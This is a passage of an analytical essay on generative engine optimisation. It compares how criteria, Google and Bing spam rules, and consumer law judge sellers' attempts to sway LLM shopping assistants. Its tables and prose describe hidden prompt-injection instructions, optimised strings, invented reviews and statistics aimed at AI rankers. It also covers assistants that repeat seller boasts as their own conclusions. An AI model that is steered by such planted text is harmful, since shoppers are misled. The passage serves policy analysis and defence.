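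A larger gap is that the first test can catch an omission only when there is an earlier version to compare. If the Marlow Mini's listing says that the machine doesn't make espresso and a rewrite deletes that line, the rewrite fails because it has dropped a qualification. If the maker never mentioned espresso, the listing passes. Yet omissions of this kind worked well in SafeGEO.

Evidence can also be authentic but one-sided. The maker could quote its 4.6 rating from one shop and leave out a 3.1 from another. Anyone could verify the 4.6, so the listing would pass the second test and still give a false impression.

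Whether a text passes the fourth test depends on where it appears. A true product description passes in a listing, because shoppers can see that it comes from a seller. The same description would fail if the maker posted it on a forum under an invented name, because the name would conceal the maker's commercial interest.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Change to the listing | Method | Intent | Effect on the shopper | Martinez's tests |
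|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | pass |
| Verified rating | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | pass |
| Invented statistic | acceptable | manipulation | depends on the shopper | fail |
| Invented review | acceptable | manipulation | depends on the shopper | fail |
| Optimised string | manipulation | unclear | depends on the shopper | fail |
| Hidden instruction | acceptable | unclear | depends on the shopper | fail |
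| True sentence for the ranker | acceptable | unclear | usually acceptable | pass |

The criteria give the same answer only for the clearer wording and the verified rating. An invented statistic about brewing speed may not affect a shopper who cares only about width, but it could lead someone in a hurry to the wrong machine. Martinez's tests give the same result for both shoppers, which makes them more practical for a platform that must decide before anyone buys anything.

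The hardest case is the true sentence written to influence the ranker. Li and colleagues' training method would label it an attack if a GEO tool had added it. But it is accurate, visible and about the product, so a shopper who reads it loses only a few seconds. If it lifts the Marlow Mini above a machine that suits the shopper better, the ranker has given too much weight to a minor point. The platform can fix that by changing the ranker, without penalising the seller for a true statement.

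### Repeating the shopper's words

The line is harder to draw when a seller copies the shopper's question. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a website that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people are likely to search for those words. An LLM is likely to recommend the site, even if the claim is false or a conventional search engine would rank another page as more relevant.

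Writing a page to match likely searches is good practice in conventional search. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) lists relevance first among its ranking factors, and relevance includes whether the words on a page match the query. In a list of links, the match helps shoppers find the page, but they still read it and decide whether to believe it. An LLM may also recommend the product because of the matching claim, so a seller could influence the answer to a shopper's question by copying its wording onto the page.

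Banning such claims could contradict ordinary search advice. Nestaas and colleagues add that enforcing a ban might require the platform to decide whether very persuasive text is true.

The claim "for small kitchens" is reasonable for a machine 14 cm wide, and a platform can check "cheapest" against other prices. "Best" is an opinion, and advertising law generally tolerates such boasts because people don't take them literally when they come from a seller. If an assistant repeats the boast as its own conclusion, the shopper no longer knows that it came from the seller and has less reason to doubt it.

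An assistant could reduce this problem by attributing claims to their source, as in "the maker describes it as the best small machine". Nestaas and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, in which the system traces each recommendation to the text that caused it. A shopper might then see that a product was recommended because of a dubious claim to be "funding world peace". They point out that nobody can yet trace a model's decisions reliably, that many users wouldn't check, and that attackers could use the explanations to learn which claims work.

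### The search engines' rules

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. This includes attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google clarified this on May 15, 2026, without adding new rules. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

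The hidden instruction clearly violates Google's policy, which bans text that a site hides from people solely to manipulate search engines. The policy's first example is white text on a white background. Text that only screen readers can detect is allowed because it helps blind visitors, so hiding text doesn't break the rule if the text is there for people.

None of Google's specific spam rules describes the optimised string, although the ban on keyword stuffing covers words that appear unnaturally or out of context. Google's general definition of spam would cover the string anyway, and the company reserves the right to act against spam that its rules don't mention.

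Google's rules less clearly prohibit the invented statistic and the invented review. The closest rule, on scams and fraud, covers "intentionally displaying false information about a business or service". Google's examples concern impostors and fake customer support, so the rule may not cover a made-up brewing time.

One true line about small offices is harmless. But if the maker published 300 nearly identical pages, one for each kind of kitchen, Google could treat them as "doorway abuse" (pages that exist to catch similar searches) or "scaled content abuse" (masses of unoriginal pages that add little value). The rule on scaled content applies no matter how the maker produced the pages. Each page might still pass all four of Martinez's tests, because they apply to one text at a time and don't take the number of pages into account.

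Google also restricts promotional articles on other companies' sites. If a well-known site hosts an outside article mainly because the site already ranks well, Google may demote the article in most of the world. In the European Economic Area, it may instead rank the part of the site containing the article separately from the rest.

Bing's rewritten guidelines cover its Copilot assistant as well as search results. They mention GEO by name as a way to make content eligible for AI answers. Search Engine Journal reports that they advise site owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put essential information near the top. The honest rewrite of the Marlow Mini listing follows all of this advice.

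The same guidelines contain a section on "Keyword Stuffing and Artificially Engineered Language", which covers content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Read literally, this could include a page that follows Bing's own advice in order to be cited, so the section's scope depends on what counts as artificial. A true sentence written for the ranker could count as either optimisation or manipulation.

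Bing's guidelines address hidden instructions more clearly. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes an earlier rule against page content that attempts prompt injection on "language models used by Bing", and the 2026 version expands this rule into a full section. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reports that a site that breaks the guidelines may lose visibility, become ineligible for AI answers or be removed from Bing's index. The earlier wording did not clearly cover a "Summarize with AI" button that sends its instruction to another company's assistant.

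### Consumer law

Search engines mainly police tricks aimed at their own systems. Consumer law deals with what sellers tell people, so it is stricter about invented reviews.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* prohibits buying or selling fake reviews. It also covers reviews by people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, and by people with no real experience of the product, as NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) explains. CORE's reviews fit that description closely. It shouldn't matter that the seller meant them for an AI ranker, since shoppers can read them too.

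The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the recipient five business days to identify the person responsible for its review policies and describe how it will comply.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. A trader that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and reviews that conceal a reward, and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep such reviews out. The UK rules took effect in April 2025, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It is less clear how these duties apply to an assistant that summarises reviews from other sites.

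EU and UK law also go further than Martinez on omissions. A seller may not leave out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. The rule applies even if no earlier version of the listing included the information.

| Change to the listing | Google's and Bing's spam rules | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | allowed | allowed |
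| Verified rating | allowed | allowed, unless the selection misleads |
| Invented statistic | unclear | prohibited if it misleads buyers |
| Invented review | unclear | specifically prohibited |
| Optimised string | prohibited as manipulation | no specific rule |
| Hidden instruction | specifically prohibited | no specific rule |
| True sentence for the ranker | allowed by Google in moderation, unclear for Bing | allowed |

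General bans on deceptive practices might also cover the string and the hidden instruction. But those bans usually depend on whether a business misled consumers, and here the text misleads a model, which then advises the consumer.

The law sometimes requires disclosure even when a review is entirely true. Suppose an employee of the Marlow Mini's maker owns the machine, likes it and writes an honest review. The FTC rule prohibits certain insiders from writing reviews without clearly disclosing their connection to the company, because readers would otherwise take the review for an independent opinion.

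Similar rules apply to advertising. EU and UK law require a clear label on articles that a trader has paid for, and EU law requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking. The ranking rule doesn't apply when a seller pays a GEO agency to improve its listing, because the search service receives no payment.

### Should sellers disclose optimisation when every claim is true?

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leaves too much commercial influence hidden. Their example is a shopper who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair while a chair company pays a GEO agency to get its products into the answer. The shopper expects neutral advice and cannot know about the agency.

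A labelled advertisement lets people discount its claims. GEO agencies can instead place promotional material in reviews, forums and reference-style articles, which the model retrieves as evidence and uses to justify its recommendation. For example, the maker of the Marlow Mini could pay for ten forum posts praising the machine's narrow width. Every post might be accurate, but together they would suggest that ten independent people had chosen to recommend it.

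Wen and colleagues also expect hidden promotion to drive out open promotion. If an unlabelled forum post persuades more shoppers than a labelled advertisement, companies that disclose their interest lose sales to those that conceal it. When people discover the practice, they may stop trusting the assistant's good recommendations too.

One proposal is for assistants to show a marker when a commercial connection has shaped the evidence or wording of an answer. The system would look for clear signals, such as tracking codes that earn a site commission, a "sponsored" tag in a link's code, or funding information in a standard format. It would show the marker only if a page with such a signal was among the model's sources or supported one of the main claims. A short note would explain that a commercial connection doesn't make the information wrong.

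Google already requires a tag of this kind on paid links, although it also accepts "nofollow". But the tag is in the page's code, where the search engine reads it and most people never look. The proposal would pass the information on to the shopper.

One objection is that the labels would often be wrong. A system that catches more hidden promotion will also flag more independent pages, and people may trust a labelled page less even when it is accurate. Critics who hold this view would have platforms punish manipulation and improve their rankings instead. Wen and colleagues agree that broad labelling would do harm, so they would rely only on clear signals and test the wording on users first, but they don't accept imperfect labels as a reason to have none.

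Others argue that citations are enough, since a sceptical shopper can open the links. Wen and colleagues reply that the links don't show which sources the engine left out. To show how unstable the selection is, they put 30 questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models, then reworded each question slightly. All three Gemini models cited a different set of sites for every reworded question, while GPT-4o did so for only 13%. Wen and colleagues don't report repeating the questions unchanged, so some of the changes in citations may be ordinary variation between runs.

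The objection that better defences will make disclosure unnecessary is weak for true claims, because these defences mostly look for false, malicious or low-quality text. Much commercial optimisation is accurate and follows the platform's rules, so even a perfect filter for falsehoods would let through the ten paid forum posts.

This reply is convincing for the forum posts but weaker for the seller's own page. Shoppers already know who wrote the Marlow Mini's listing, and learning that the maker hired a copywriter wouldn't help them judge the machine. Wen and colleagues nonetheless want platforms to require attribution "when optimization is present", which could cover almost every professionally edited web page. A narrower rule would require disclosure only when a seller pays for text that appears to come from someone else.

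Their clear signals would appear mainly beside sources that already disclose their commercial interest, because a seller who secretly pays for forum posts leaves no "sponsored" tag to find. If the signals reduce trust, they would therefore give hidden promotion a further advantage. Wen and colleagues would counter this by demoting sources that conceal commercial influence, but a platform would first have to find them, probably through payment records or patterns across accounts.
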